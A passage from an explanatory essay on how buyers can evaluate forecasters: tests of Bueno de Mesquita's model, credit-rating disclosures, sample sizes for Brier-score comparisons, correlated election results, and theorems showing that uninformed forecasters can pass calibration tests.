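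| Issues tested | Model | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with expert estimates of flexibility | 8.9 | 11.8 | 29.4 |
| 37 with no earlier EU position to fall back on | 16.9 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| All 162 in the main collection | 22.8 | 22.5 | 28.2 |

On all 162 issues, an average that anyone could calculate in a spreadsheet did as well as the model. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the other 125 issues were a poor test because EU governments had settled positions on them and tended to cooperate, whereas his model assumes hard bargaining. He also had no data on flexibility for any of the issues and had to give every government the same middling value. Both points are reasonable, but they mean the clearest evidence for his model comes from nine decisions. A customer would also have to know before the negotiations which type of issue they faced. Bueno de Mesquita agrees with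 Tetlock that the model needs more blind tests against more rivals.

### The experts or the model?

The nine decisions also show how much the forecasts depend on the experts who supply the inputs. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced the experts' estimates of flexibility with the same middling value for everyone, the model's average error rose from 8.9 points to 21.9, compared with 11.8 for the weighted average. On these issues, a customer whose experts could not say which governments were likely to give way would have done better to use the weighted average.

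The CIA's test partly separated the model's contribution from that of its inputs, because the experts who provided the data also made forecasts, and theirs were exactly right less often. The model may have applied the experts' knowledge more consistently than they did, much as Goldberg's equations outperformed the clinicians they imitated. But the test did not include a plain average of the same experts' inputs, so it could not show that the theory of bargaining explained the model's advantage.

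The most famous forecast attributed to the model has the same problem. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita published a prediction about who would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini. According to the magazine profile, his model predicted Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, "an obscure junior cleric", although Khomeini had already named a different successor. After Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

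The web page *Criticism of Bueno de Mesquita's Theories* (2011) compares this story with the 1984 paper. The Iranian experts who supplied the paper's inputs gave the junior clerics under Rafsanjani 11.3% of all influence, more than any other individual on the list. They gave Khamenei, who was already president, 10.7% and Khomeini's chosen successor, Ayatollah Montazeri, 0.1%. In November 1982 the *New York Times* reported that most politicians in Tehran expected those three men to share power after Khomeini's death, and that Rafsanjani was considered the most able of them.

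The forecast was still a good one, made five years in advance. The paper gave Khamenei a narrow advantage over Rafsanjani although the experts had rated Rafsanjani's faction as slightly more influential, so the model may have added something to their ratings. But the inputs already contained most of what made the prediction look miraculous, the rise of Rafsanjani and the fall of Montazeri.

### An attempt to rebuild it

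Scholz, Calbert and Smith, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, tried to reconstruct the older model from Bueno de Mesquita's publications. They found that no single paper contained the whole method and that some equations contradicted others, so they had to fill the gaps with their own interpretation.

Their program reproduced part of the emissions example. For Belgium and France, it put every relationship with another government in the same broad category (such as conflict or compromise) as the published graphs did. It matched a third graph, labelled "Netherlands", only when they ran the calculation for Luxembourg, and they concluded that the published graph was wrong. When they tried an example from a 1997 paper, their results were "wildly different" from those in the paper.

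They also found that the forecast did not settle on one value. In the emissions example, their version predicted a delay of 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The actual delay was 8.83 years, so someone who knew that and could choose which round to stop at would look extremely accurate. Bueno de Mesquita had used both 100% and 50% in print as the probability that an unchallenged government keeps its position, and changing it from 100% to 50% moved some governments into a different category.

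Scholz and colleagues concluded that it was too early to adopt the model for their purposes. Their work does not show that his forecasts were inaccurate, because they did not test any new ones, and the instability could come from their reconstruction. Only someone with the original code could find out, so keeping it secret prevents others from checking, even though the mathematics is public.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave descriptions of six real conflicts to game theorists and to other people using unaided judgement. The game theorists predicted the decision correctly 37% of the time and the others 28%. Groups who acted out the conflicts were right 64% of the time. A follow-up with eight conflicts, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), found no difference between game theorists (31%) and students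 (32%). These experiments tested game theorists' predictions, not Bueno de Mesquita's software, so they don't settle whether the software is accurate. But they suggest that a buyer shouldn't accept a forecast just because it comes from a respected theory.

### What credit rating agencies must disclose

Credit ratings are one example of a fuller record. A grade such as AAA or BB is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. US rules require agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose how they reach their ratings and how those ratings have performed.

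A credit rating agency must publish a description of its methodologies. With each rating, it must also provide a form that identifies the methodology it used, the main assumptions, and those that would change the rating most if wrong. An investor who thinks house prices will fall further than the agency assumes can use the form to judge whether the rating is too generous. Investors can also look for cases where an agency departed from its stated method. These disclosures don't show that the method works, and US law forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or methodologies.

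The performance statistics cover every borrower or security that had a given grade at the start of a one-, three- or ten-year period. They show how many kept the grade, moved to another one or defaulted, and how many ratings the agency withdrew. Users can check whether lower grades default more often. Because the tables start with everyone in the grade, an agency cannot hide its failures by leaving them out. Agencies must also release the histories of individual ratings after a delay, so that outsiders can calculate their own statistics.

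Ratings are grades rather than probabilities, so the tables alone cannot show whether they are well calibrated. The form that comes with each rating must therefore include the expected probability of default, which users can compare with actual defaults. They still have to find their own baseline, such as the extra interest that investors demand on a risky bond. The disclosures also do not show how much of a rating came from the published method and how much from the judgement of the committee that approved it.

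### Models of the AI industry

People who debate AI policy often need to know how many advanced chips a country can obtain, or how much electricity data centres will use in two years. Some of the most detailed estimates come from research firms that sell subscriptions. SemiAnalysis, one of the best known, offers models of chip production and of individual data centres, and policy writers cite its figures. It explains some of its reasoning in public articles but reserves the full models for paying customers.

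SemiAnalysis is not known to have published a scored record of its forecasts, and no one outside the firm appears to have compiled one. Its estimates may be very good, but a policymaker who relies on them is trusting the firm's reputation, its visible reasoning and the fact that customers keep paying, none of which measures accuracy.

Some of these forecasts would be easy to score. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, so anyone with an earlier forecast could compare its error with that of the company's guidance or stock analysts' average estimate. Satellite images and utility records can show whether a data centre opened on time. An estimate of how many smuggled chips have reached China is much harder to score, because the true number may never become public.

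Long-time subscribers who have kept dated copies of past releases could build such a record themselves. They would need to include every forecast that has come due, use the version from before the outcome, and decide in advance how to treat figures that companies later revise.

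## How long must a record be to separate skill from luck?

Even a complete list of a firm's forecasts may be too short to show skill. Suppose 1,024 people toss coins to guess the outcomes of ten events, each as likely to happen as not. On average, 512 of them will get the first event right, 256 will get the first two right, and one will get all ten right. Another ten will make only one mistake. If the person with the perfect record starts selling forecasts, customers will hear about that record without learning that 1,023 other people were also guessing.

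A perfect record is still evidence of skill. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose 1% of forecasters are skilled and call such events correctly 70% of the time, while everyone else guesses. The chance that a forecaster with ten correct calls out of ten is skilled is:

(0.01 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.01 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.99 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.23

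If 1% of 100,000 forecasters were skilled, about 28 skilled people and 97 guessers would get all ten calls right. A perfect record therefore raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 1% to 23%, but the forecaster is still more likely to have been lucky. The result also depends on how common skill is, and the chance would rise to 76% if 10% of forecasters were skilled.

A longer record can be stronger evidence even if it contains many mistakes. A skilled forecaster in this example would typically get 70 calls right out of 100, and a record like that raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 1% to 97%.

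### How many questions does a comparison need?

When forecasters state probabilities, a buyer can compare their Brier scores. The number of questions the buyer needs is approximately:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / d)²

In this formula, d is the average advantage the buyer wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question. The figure 1.645 gives a source with no advantage a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The figure 0.842 gives a source with an advantage of d an 80% chance of passing. If d is 0.02 and s is 0.15, the buyer needs 348 questions.

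Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derive these numbers in *Foresight Arena* for their benchmark, which compares AI programs' forecasts with Polymarket prices. They get a spread of 0.15 when a program and the market disagree by 15 percentage points about events with even odds.

| Average Brier advantage | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
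| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. An advantage of 0.02 isn't trivial. A forecaster with exactly the right probabilities would have that advantage over one who was always 14 percentage points off. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test of an AI system on 64 market questions, which the system's developers said were too few to tell it apart from the market. With the same spread of 0.15, a test of 64 questions would reliably detect only an advantage of about 0.047 or more.

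The formula assumes that both forecasters answered the same questions. If they didn't, the buyer needs far more questions, because scores vary much more between easy and hard questions than between two competent forecasters on the same question. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), forecasters hired by Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.157 on 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.019, so their long-run average could plausibly be from 0.12 to 0.19. If two sources had scores that varied this much and answered separate sets of questions, a buyer would need about 1,700 questions from each to detect an advantage of 0.02. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) recommends comparing scores question by question for this reason. This comparison can identify a forecaster who is only slightly better, as long as the advantage is consistent.

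Calibration is also hard to judge from a short record. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that if ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, any total from five to nine would be consistent with good calibration. A buyer could detect only very poor calibration from those ten results.

A buyer who must choose between two sources now can still learn something from a shorter record. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) considers events with a true chance of 50%. A forecaster who is always ten points off has about a 16% chance of outscoring one who gives the true probability over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, used events with many different probabilities. A forecaster who was off by an average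 of 6.5 points beat one who gave the true probabilities in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. The source with the better score is usually the better forecaster, but a narrow lead does not justify paying much more.

MacKay won the York University mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup and applied this reasoning to the result. After 64 matches, MacKay's average score was 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who had copied bookmakers' odds. MacKay estimates that a lead of about 0.02 would have been convincing, and concludes that the winners of these tournaments "had probably got lucky".

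### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the port authority's source forecasts strikes at ten ports where the workers share one union contract. If the union and the employers reach a deal, none of the ports has a strike. The source is therefore right or wrong about all ten at once, and the ten forecasts amount to a single test of its skill.

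Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the uncertainty in a forecaster's measured accuracy when results within an election are correlated. It implies that N results, each with a correlation of ρ with every other, are worth only this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, fifty state results count as fewer than five independent results. Adding every county's result would not help much, because the equivalent number of independent results can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

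State results are correlated because a late change in the national mood, or a type of voter who doesn't answer polls, affects many states at once. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) found that two underlying factors explained the vast majority of the variation in state voters' preferences in 2024. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) estimated the standard deviation of the number of contests Donald Trump would win in 2020, among the 50 states and the District of Columbia. It was 1.79 if the results were independent, but 3.66 after allowing for states that tend to vote alike. On that estimate, the 51 results gave about as much evidence as twelve independent ones.

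Repeated forecasts of the same event cause a similar problem. The election forecasting site FiveThirtyEight once published a calibration graph based on hundreds of thousands of predictions. Gelman and colleagues point out that the graph counted a new prediction for each contest every day, so the predictions covered far fewer events, all from a handful of election years.

### How many elections would it take?

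Grimmer and colleagues used generous assumptions to calculate how long it would take to identify a good forecaster of US presidential elections. Their first calculation compares a forecaster whose skill never changes with a pundit who tosses a coin, and treats each election as independent of the last. FiveThirtyEight had favoured the winner in three of the previous four elections, so the researchers considered a forecaster who is right 75% of the time. That forecaster would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than the pundit. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time would need six elections, and one who is right 55% of the time would need 559.

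They then compared probability forecasts, supposing that the favourite in every election truly has an 89% chance of winning, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. A forecaster who always says 89% needs seven elections to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who always says 50%. To have the same chance against a rival who always says 85%, the forecaster needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years. Few decisions depend on the difference between 85% and 89%, so this long wait is less of a problem than it sounds.

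Their most realistic calculation used state results. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to simulate thousands of years of elections, including the correlations between states. They then counted how many elections it took to reliably tell the true model from four other forecasts. The table shows the results for two measures, the Brier score for state winners and the squared error in each candidate's electoral votes.

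| Rival forecast | Elections needed, using state Brier scores | Elections needed, using electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 29 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 529 |
| The Economist | 21 | 302 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 22 | 33 |

Even the quickest of these comparisons would take 56 years. It would take longer in reality, because the simulation repeats the 2020 election under identical conditions, while real voters, polls and models change. A forecaster can also have a good overall record on states but be bad at predicting the president, by doing well on dozens of safe states and badly on the few that decide the election.

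The real results are just as inconclusive. Forecasts based on polls were more accurate in 2008 and 2012, while forecasts based on "fundamentals" such as economic growth were more accurate in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average error in the national vote share was 0.9 percentage points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 for those based on fundamentals.

### What can vote shares and the model add?

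The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helps build The Economist's election model, replied to Grimmer and colleagues in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He agreed that there are too few elections to rank good forecasters, but thought Grimmer's team had exaggerated how hard it is to beat a coin toss because they counted only wins and losses. A good model in 1984 would have predicted that Ronald Reagan would win and also that he would get about 60% of the two-party vote, whereas a coin toss can't predict a vote share.

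A list of correctly predicted winners provides little evidence of skill, because landslides are easy to call and calling a near tie correctly is largely luck. Gelman and colleagues make this criticism of the historian Allan Lichtman's "13 keys to the presidency", a checklist that supposedly predicted every winner for several decades. Comparing predicted and actual vote shares provides evidence from every election, because a forecaster can be off by one point or by six even when the winner is obvious.

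Checking vote shares can reveal a bias that counting correct calls misses. In 2020, FiveThirtyEight favoured the wrong candidate in three of the 56 contests for electoral votes, fewer than the five or so its own probabilities implied. But it underestimated Trump's vote share in 47 of 51 places, by an average of 1.9 percentage points. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election* found that this bias was statistically significant even after a rough allowance for correlation between states. The bias had little effect on the number of correct calls because most states weren't close.

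State vote shares can also reveal overconfidence. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* reports that when The Economist's team applied their model retroactively to 2008, 2012 and 2016, nearly 10% of state results fell outside the model's 95% ranges, when only about 5% should have. A backtest on only three elections could not measure the problem precisely, but it gave the team a reason to look for one.

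People who know something about a forecasting model can find faults in it before the election. FiveThirtyEight kept its code secret in 2020 but published 40,000 simulated elections, which Gelman analysed in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020). In the simulations where Trump lost New Jersey, as expected, he won Alaska 80% of the time, but in the few where he won New Jersey, he won Alaska only 58% of the time. Gelman thought this was backwards, because a Republican victory in New Jersey would probably mean that Trump was doing better than expected everywhere. Nate Silver, FiveThirtyEight's founder, replied that the correlations came from detailed data and that Gelman's criticisms were "more debatable than wrong".

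Gelman's team investigated their own election model after it gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which they thought was too high. They found bugs, and correlations between states that were too low. Correcting these problems lowered the figure only to 98%. No realistic number of elections could have shown that this change was an improvement.

Grimmer and colleagues replied that if the pundit knew which elections had obvious winners, forecasters would need even longer to prove they were better, and Gelman accepted this. A buyer can therefore use election results to reject a very bad model, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016, but has to choose between reasonable models on other grounds.

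### Picking the top name on a leaderboard

So far the buyer has tested one source chosen in advance. Choosing the best of many creates a multiple comparisons problem. If 100 forecasters with no advantage over the market each take a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, five will pass on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates, which lowers the false-alarm rate for each test to 0.05%. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 then takes about 960 questions instead of 348. The problem is greater on longer leaderboards such as ForecastBench. *The copier line* compared 527 entries there with a market price and found none that demonstrably beat it.

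The leader's score will also tend to fall on new questions, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 100 forecasters have true advantages over the market that follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. After 100 questions, luck adds a further error with a standard deviation of 0.015 (0.15 divided by the square root of 100). The leader will typically appear to have an advantage of about 0.045. But the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill is only

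0.01² / (0.01² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.31

so the buyer should expect an advantage of about 0.014 on the next set of questions. After 1,000 questions, skill would account for 82% of the variation, and the leader would keep most of the apparent advantage.

The winner of a forecasting tournament may not be among the best forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments in which 300 contestants answered 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in true ability. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers, so their scores were nearly the same. Less accurate contestants gave more varied answers, and a few erred by luck toward the actual outcomes.

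This extreme result disappears if even the best contestants make sizeable errors, though the winner is still often outside the top few. Aldous also assumes that contestants make independent mistakes and report the probabilities they believe. In real contests, people who read the same news often make the same mistakes, and contestants may gamble on extreme forecasts to win.

The best way to separate skill from luck is to choose forecasters on one set of questions and measure their accuracy on another. Aldous doubts that doing well in one tournament is strong evidence of ability. But the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters kept their lead on new questions the following year, which is much better evidence of skill than the scores that got them selected. A buyer can do the same by noting the top five names on a leaderboard today and counting only the scores they earn afterward.

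### Which subjects supply enough outcomes?

Weather forecasters can build a long record quickly. A daily rain forecast for one city produces more than 350 outcomes a year. Wet days tend to come in runs, so they count as fewer than 350 independent results, but adding forecasts for distant cities can make up the difference. In sport, a regular Major League Baseball season has 2,430 games, enough to detect an advantage of 0.01 if the games are roughly independent.

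Financial markets produce new prices every trading day, but many shares rise and fall together, so results for different shares are often not independent. Traders also compete to exploit any pattern that predicts prices, so a forecaster's advantage is likely to be small. If it is only 0.005, the buyer needs more than 5,000 independent results.

Presidential elections happen every four years, so 350 of them would take 1,400 years. Wars are also rare. A forecaster can answer many questions about a single war, such as whether a city will fall by June or whether a ceasefire will last a month, but the answers often depend on the same few developments.

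Skill is even harder to separate from luck in pandemic forecasts, because the useful ones usually give small probabilities. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether the chance of a severe pandemic next year is 1% or 3%, which could greatly change how much it should spend on preparation. If the true chance is 1% every year, the ministry would need about 600 years of results to distinguish, with the same test as before, a source that always forecasts 1% from one that always forecasts 3%. Scoring the two sources on 100 countries separately would not shorten the wait much, because a pandemic would reach most of those countries at once.

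## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the test?

A long record protects a buyer from lucky forecasters, but not always from one who knows how the buyer will judge the record and chooses forecasts to pass. Since the 1990s, statisticians and economists have studied the extreme case of a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject but sees the test in advance and wants only to pass it. Such a forecaster can pass many reasonable tests, including the usual calibration test.

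Suppose a buyer compares a forecaster's average forecast of rain with the share of days on which it rained, and rejects the forecaster if the two are far apart. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a recipe for passing. The forecaster says 100% if past forecasts have been too low on average, 0% if they have been too high, and 50% if their average matches the share of rainy days exactly. The total error is the sum of the forecasts minus the number of rainy days. It cannot fall after a forecast of 100% or rise after a forecast of 0%, so it never exceeds half a rainy day in either direction, even though the forecasts are useless.

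### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A calibration test is stricter because it checks each stated probability separately. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a proof that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. They had written up the result by 1991, but many journals rejected it without review because it "cannot be true", according to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022).

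The journals' disbelief is understandable, because no fixed rule can pass the test on every sequence of weather. An opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's rule could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but a guarantee that covers every sequence must cover this one.

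The forecaster can still pass the test by choosing at random between two neighbouring probabilities. The opponent may know the odds of each choice, but not which number the forecaster will announce. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a simple way to do this. The forecaster uses a fixed set of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a tally for each one of how many rainy days followed it, minus the number expected at that probability. If any tally is zero, the forecaster announces that probability. Otherwise the forecaster chooses at random between two neighbours, where the lower has had too much rain and the higher too little. Such a pair must exist because a forecast of 0% can't have had too little rain and a forecast of 100% can't have had too much.

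Suppose the forecaster has said 40% on 50 days and 50% on 40 days. Each group should have had 20 rainy days, but they had 23 and 14, so the tallies are +3 and −6. The forecaster now chooses between the two forecasts at random, saying 40% with probability two-thirds and 50% with probability one-third, so that the tallies weighted by these probabilities cancel out. The new error is 1 (rain) or 0 (dry) minus the forecast. The product of this error and the tally for the announced forecast is positive if the new error adds to the old ones and negative if it offsets them.

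| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for certain | +1.8 | −1.2 |
| 50% for certain | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| 40% with chance 2/3, 50% with chance 1/3 | +0.2 on average | +0.2 on average |

An opponent who knew the forecast would be 40% would make it rain, and one who knew it would be 50% would keep it dry. When the forecaster chooses between the two at random, the weather makes no difference. The remaining 0.2 comes from the gap between 40% and 50%, and a finer scale makes it smaller. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster only makes up for past errors and predicts nothing.

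The guarantee holds only over a long run of forecasts. Hart proves that N³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for an average error of 10 percentage points, and 8,000 are enough for 5.

The forecaster must also keep the random choice secret until the outcome is fixed. That is easy with the weather, which doesn't respond to forecasts, but a union leader could read a published strike forecast and then decide whether to call the strike. However, Foster and Hart show that an ignorant forecaster can pass without randomising, even when everyone sees the forecast first, if the buyer blends the results of nearby forecasts, such as 69.9% and 70%.

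### Would a harder test help?

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass far more than calibration tests. His theorem covers any test that ends after a finite number of outcomes and almost never rejects a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. If a truthful expert would pass with a probability of at least 95%, an ignorant forecaster can randomize their forecasts so that they pass with a probability of 95%, or as close to that as they like, whatever the outcomes turn out to be.

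The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent, Nature, who chooses the outcomes and may do so at random. If the forecaster knew the odds Nature was using, those odds would be the true probabilities, and the forecaster could pass at least 95% of the time by announcing them. So for every strategy of Nature, the forecaster has a reply that wins at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem, which applies to games where one player's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster also has a single random strategy that does about as well against all of Nature's strategies.

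That last step is valid in these games because the players can randomise and, in the simplest version, have only finitely many options. Sandroni used a more general minimax theorem to cover the infinitely many probabilities a forecaster could state. The same reasoning can fail elsewhere, as in Hart's example that every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of all children.

The proof shows that a winning strategy exists without showing how to find it, and for a complicated test the calculation might be impractical. But some tests that look demanding are easy to pass. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example in which a forecaster passes if the actual outcomes were more likely according to their forecasts than according to a baseline. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. An ignorant forecaster can pick one combination at random, declare it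 impossible and make all the others slightly more likely than the baseline does. If the baseline gives every combination a probability of 1/1,024, the forecaster gives each of the others 1/1,023. The forecaster fails only if the excluded combination occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance because it was picked at random.

### Predictions about events that did not happen

Sandroni's theorem applies to tests that end. Olszewski and Sandroni extended it to tests with no fixed end date, in which the buyer can reject the forecaster at any time. An ignorant forecaster can pass these too, as long as the test almost never rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and the buyer relies only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made.

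There are tests that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, but they require the forecaster to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a probability for what happens next after every possible history. For ten days of rain forecasts, a complete theory contains 1,023 probabilities instead of ten, and most of them concern histories that will never occur.

Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give an example in which a forecaster supplies a buyer with a complete theory of the colours of an endless sequence of swans. Under any theory, the probability that the first n swans are white but a black one appears later falls towards zero as n grows. The buyer can therefore choose an n that makes this probability less than 1%, and reject the theory if the first n swans are white and a black one appears later. Someone with the true theory has less than a 1% chance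 of failing. Even if an ignorant forecaster chooses at random from a list of theories, a black swan after a long enough initial run of white ones would lead the buyer to reject every theory on the list.

To calculate n, the buyer needs the whole theory, including its predictions for an unbroken run of white swans, even though a black one has since appeared. If no black swan ever appears, every forecaster passes, so this is a proof that ignorance can be exposed in principle, not a practical test. Few human experts could supply a complete theory. A labour commentator who puts the chance of a dock strike at 70% has probably never considered most of the ways the negotiations might go. A consultancy with a computer model is better placed, because it could run the model on invented histories and give the buyer the results without revealing the code.

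### Which assumptions can a buyer drop?

The theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test, or at least how likely the buyer is to choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no strategy has a positive chance of passing every test of this kind. A buyer who chose the test after receiving the forecasts would be harder to fool, but could also choose a test that suits a forecaster they prefer.

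A second forecaster can help more. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, proved that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a buyer can find out which in a fixed time, without any predictions about events that didn't happen. The buyer multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the actual outcomes and compares the two products. If it rains on 70 days out of 100, someone who said 70% every day gave that sequence a probability more than 3,700 times as high as someone who said 50%. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes the exact guarantee, which is that either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the other one's forecasts were close to the informed one's, in which case the buyer loses little by choosing wrongly.

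A comparative test depends on one of the two forecasters being informed. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) cites a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that two uninformed forecasters, acting independently, can both pass such a test even with unlimited data. A port authority that compares two consultancies this way may therefore pass both when neither is informed.

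Buyers can also restrict which theories they will consider. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of rain is the same every day and unaffected by the past, but only a real expert knows what it is. The forecaster has to name the number in advance, and the share of rainy days will gradually show whether it was right. If the candidates are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, someone who guesses has a one in ten chance of being right.

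Pomatto found a general condition under which such restrictions make testing possible. The condition involves an outsider who is unsure which of the permitted theories is true and forecasts with a weighted average of them. Testing can work if some choice of weights makes the outsider's forecasts very different from those of every permitted theory. The buyer then passes a forecaster only if the forecaster gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the outsider did.

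Without a restriction of this kind, a forecaster can present ignorance as a theory. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) considers a looser assumption, that the order of wet and dry days doesn't matter. Under that assumption, one acceptable theory is that the daily chance of rain is either 30% or 70%, with each equally likely, although this sounds like an admission of not knowing. With any finite amount of data, an ignorant forecaster can still pass. Restrictions are also hard to justify for strikes or wars, because nobody can list all the processes that might produce them, and a buyer who leaves out the true one will reject the real expert.

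Another approach is to pay for accuracy instead of awarding a pass. Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that pays a forecaster the difference between their Brier score and a rival's, plus a small bonus. The same calculation works with a baseline as the rival. If the true probability is p, the baseline is b and the forecaster says f, the forecaster's expected advantage is

(b − p)² − (f − p)²

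Suppose the baseline for the dock strike is 40%. If the true chance is 70%, an expert who says so expects to beat the baseline's score by 0.09. If the true chance is 40%, someone who bluffs by saying 70% expects to score 0.09 worse than the baseline. Copying the baseline gives an advantage of zero. A forecaster who knows nothing has no strategy that guarantees a positive expected advantage, because the baseline might be right.

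This avoids Sandroni's theorem by no longer guaranteeing that every truthful expert will pass. An expert who knows that the baseline is correct earns nothing beyond the bonus. This seems fair because the buyer already had that number for free.

Barreras and Riascos assume that ignorant forecasters judge the contract by its worst case, so one who is willing to gamble might sign it. Two ignorant forecasters who gave identical answers would both collect the bonus. The contract also works only if the forecaster can lose money, and a consultancy that charges a fixed fee risks little more than its reputation by bluffing.

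### What should a buyer conclude?

The theorems most undermine the judgment of buyers who treat good calibration as proof of expertise. One point on FiveThirtyEight's calibration graph covers 107,962 forecasts of about 10%, and 9% of those events happened. Foster and Hart argue that results like this, and the good calibration of superforecasters, are unsurprising because calibration is easy to achieve. They don't suggest that these forecasters use the trick deliberately, and they note that forecasters also face tests of accuracy such as the Brier score.

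The Brier score exposes the trick because it rewards discrimination as well as calibration. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) recommends it over calibration alone for testing experts. An ignorant forecaster who stays calibrated by randomising will score about as well as someone who always states the overall frequency of rain, but is not guaranteed to score better. A buyer who compares the forecaster with that baseline will see no skill.

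Foster and Hart also show that a buyer can correct a source's miscalibration as the forecasts come in, without waiting for a long record. Each time the source forecasts 70%, the buyer replaces that number with how often the event happened after the source's earlier 70% forecasts. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the source's calibration error, whatever the sequence of outcomes. A buyer should therefore pay for a source's discrimination rather than its calibration.

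Real experts can exploit calibration tests too. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an informed forecaster who wants to influence a decision and must stay calibrated to be believed. Suppose the port authority's consultancy also sells rerouting services. It knows that, of 30 disputes, ten have a 90% chance of ending in a strike and 20 have a 20% chance. If it reports those probabilities, the authority reroutes cargo ten times. Instead, it reports 55% for the ten high-risk disputes and ten of the others. About 11 of those 20 disputes end in strikes, so the forecasts are calibrated, and the authority reroutes 20 times. Each of the ten extra reroutings costs $500,000 but avoids an expected loss of only $200,000, so the authority wastes $3 million.

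The slanted forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.218, against 0.137 for honest ones. A forecaster who always stated the overall frequency of strikes would score about 0.246, so the consultancy still beats the baseline. The authority would discover the slant only by comparing the consultancy with a better-informed rival, or by asking what else the consultancy sells.

Sandroni's theorem is less of a threat to a buyer who measures average accuracy, because it concerns pass-or-fail tests that must accept every truthful expert. It does not show how an ignorant forecaster could beat a good baseline by a worthwhile margin. But Pomatto's trick of excluding one combination in 1,024 could fool a buyer who checks only whether a forecaster beat the baseline, and not by how much.

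### Staking everything on one election

Even a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty if only the top-ranked forecaster wins a prize. Suppose a contest asks 100 yes-or-no questions about government policy next year, and an election between parties A and B is a toss-up. Each event has a 90% chance of happening if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster therefore says 50% for every question. A gambler assumes that one party will win and says 90% for every question if it is A, or 10% if it is B. The table shows their expected Brier scores.

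| Forecaster | If A wins | If B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 50% on every question | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambles on A, 90% on every question | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Gambles on B, 10% on every question | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

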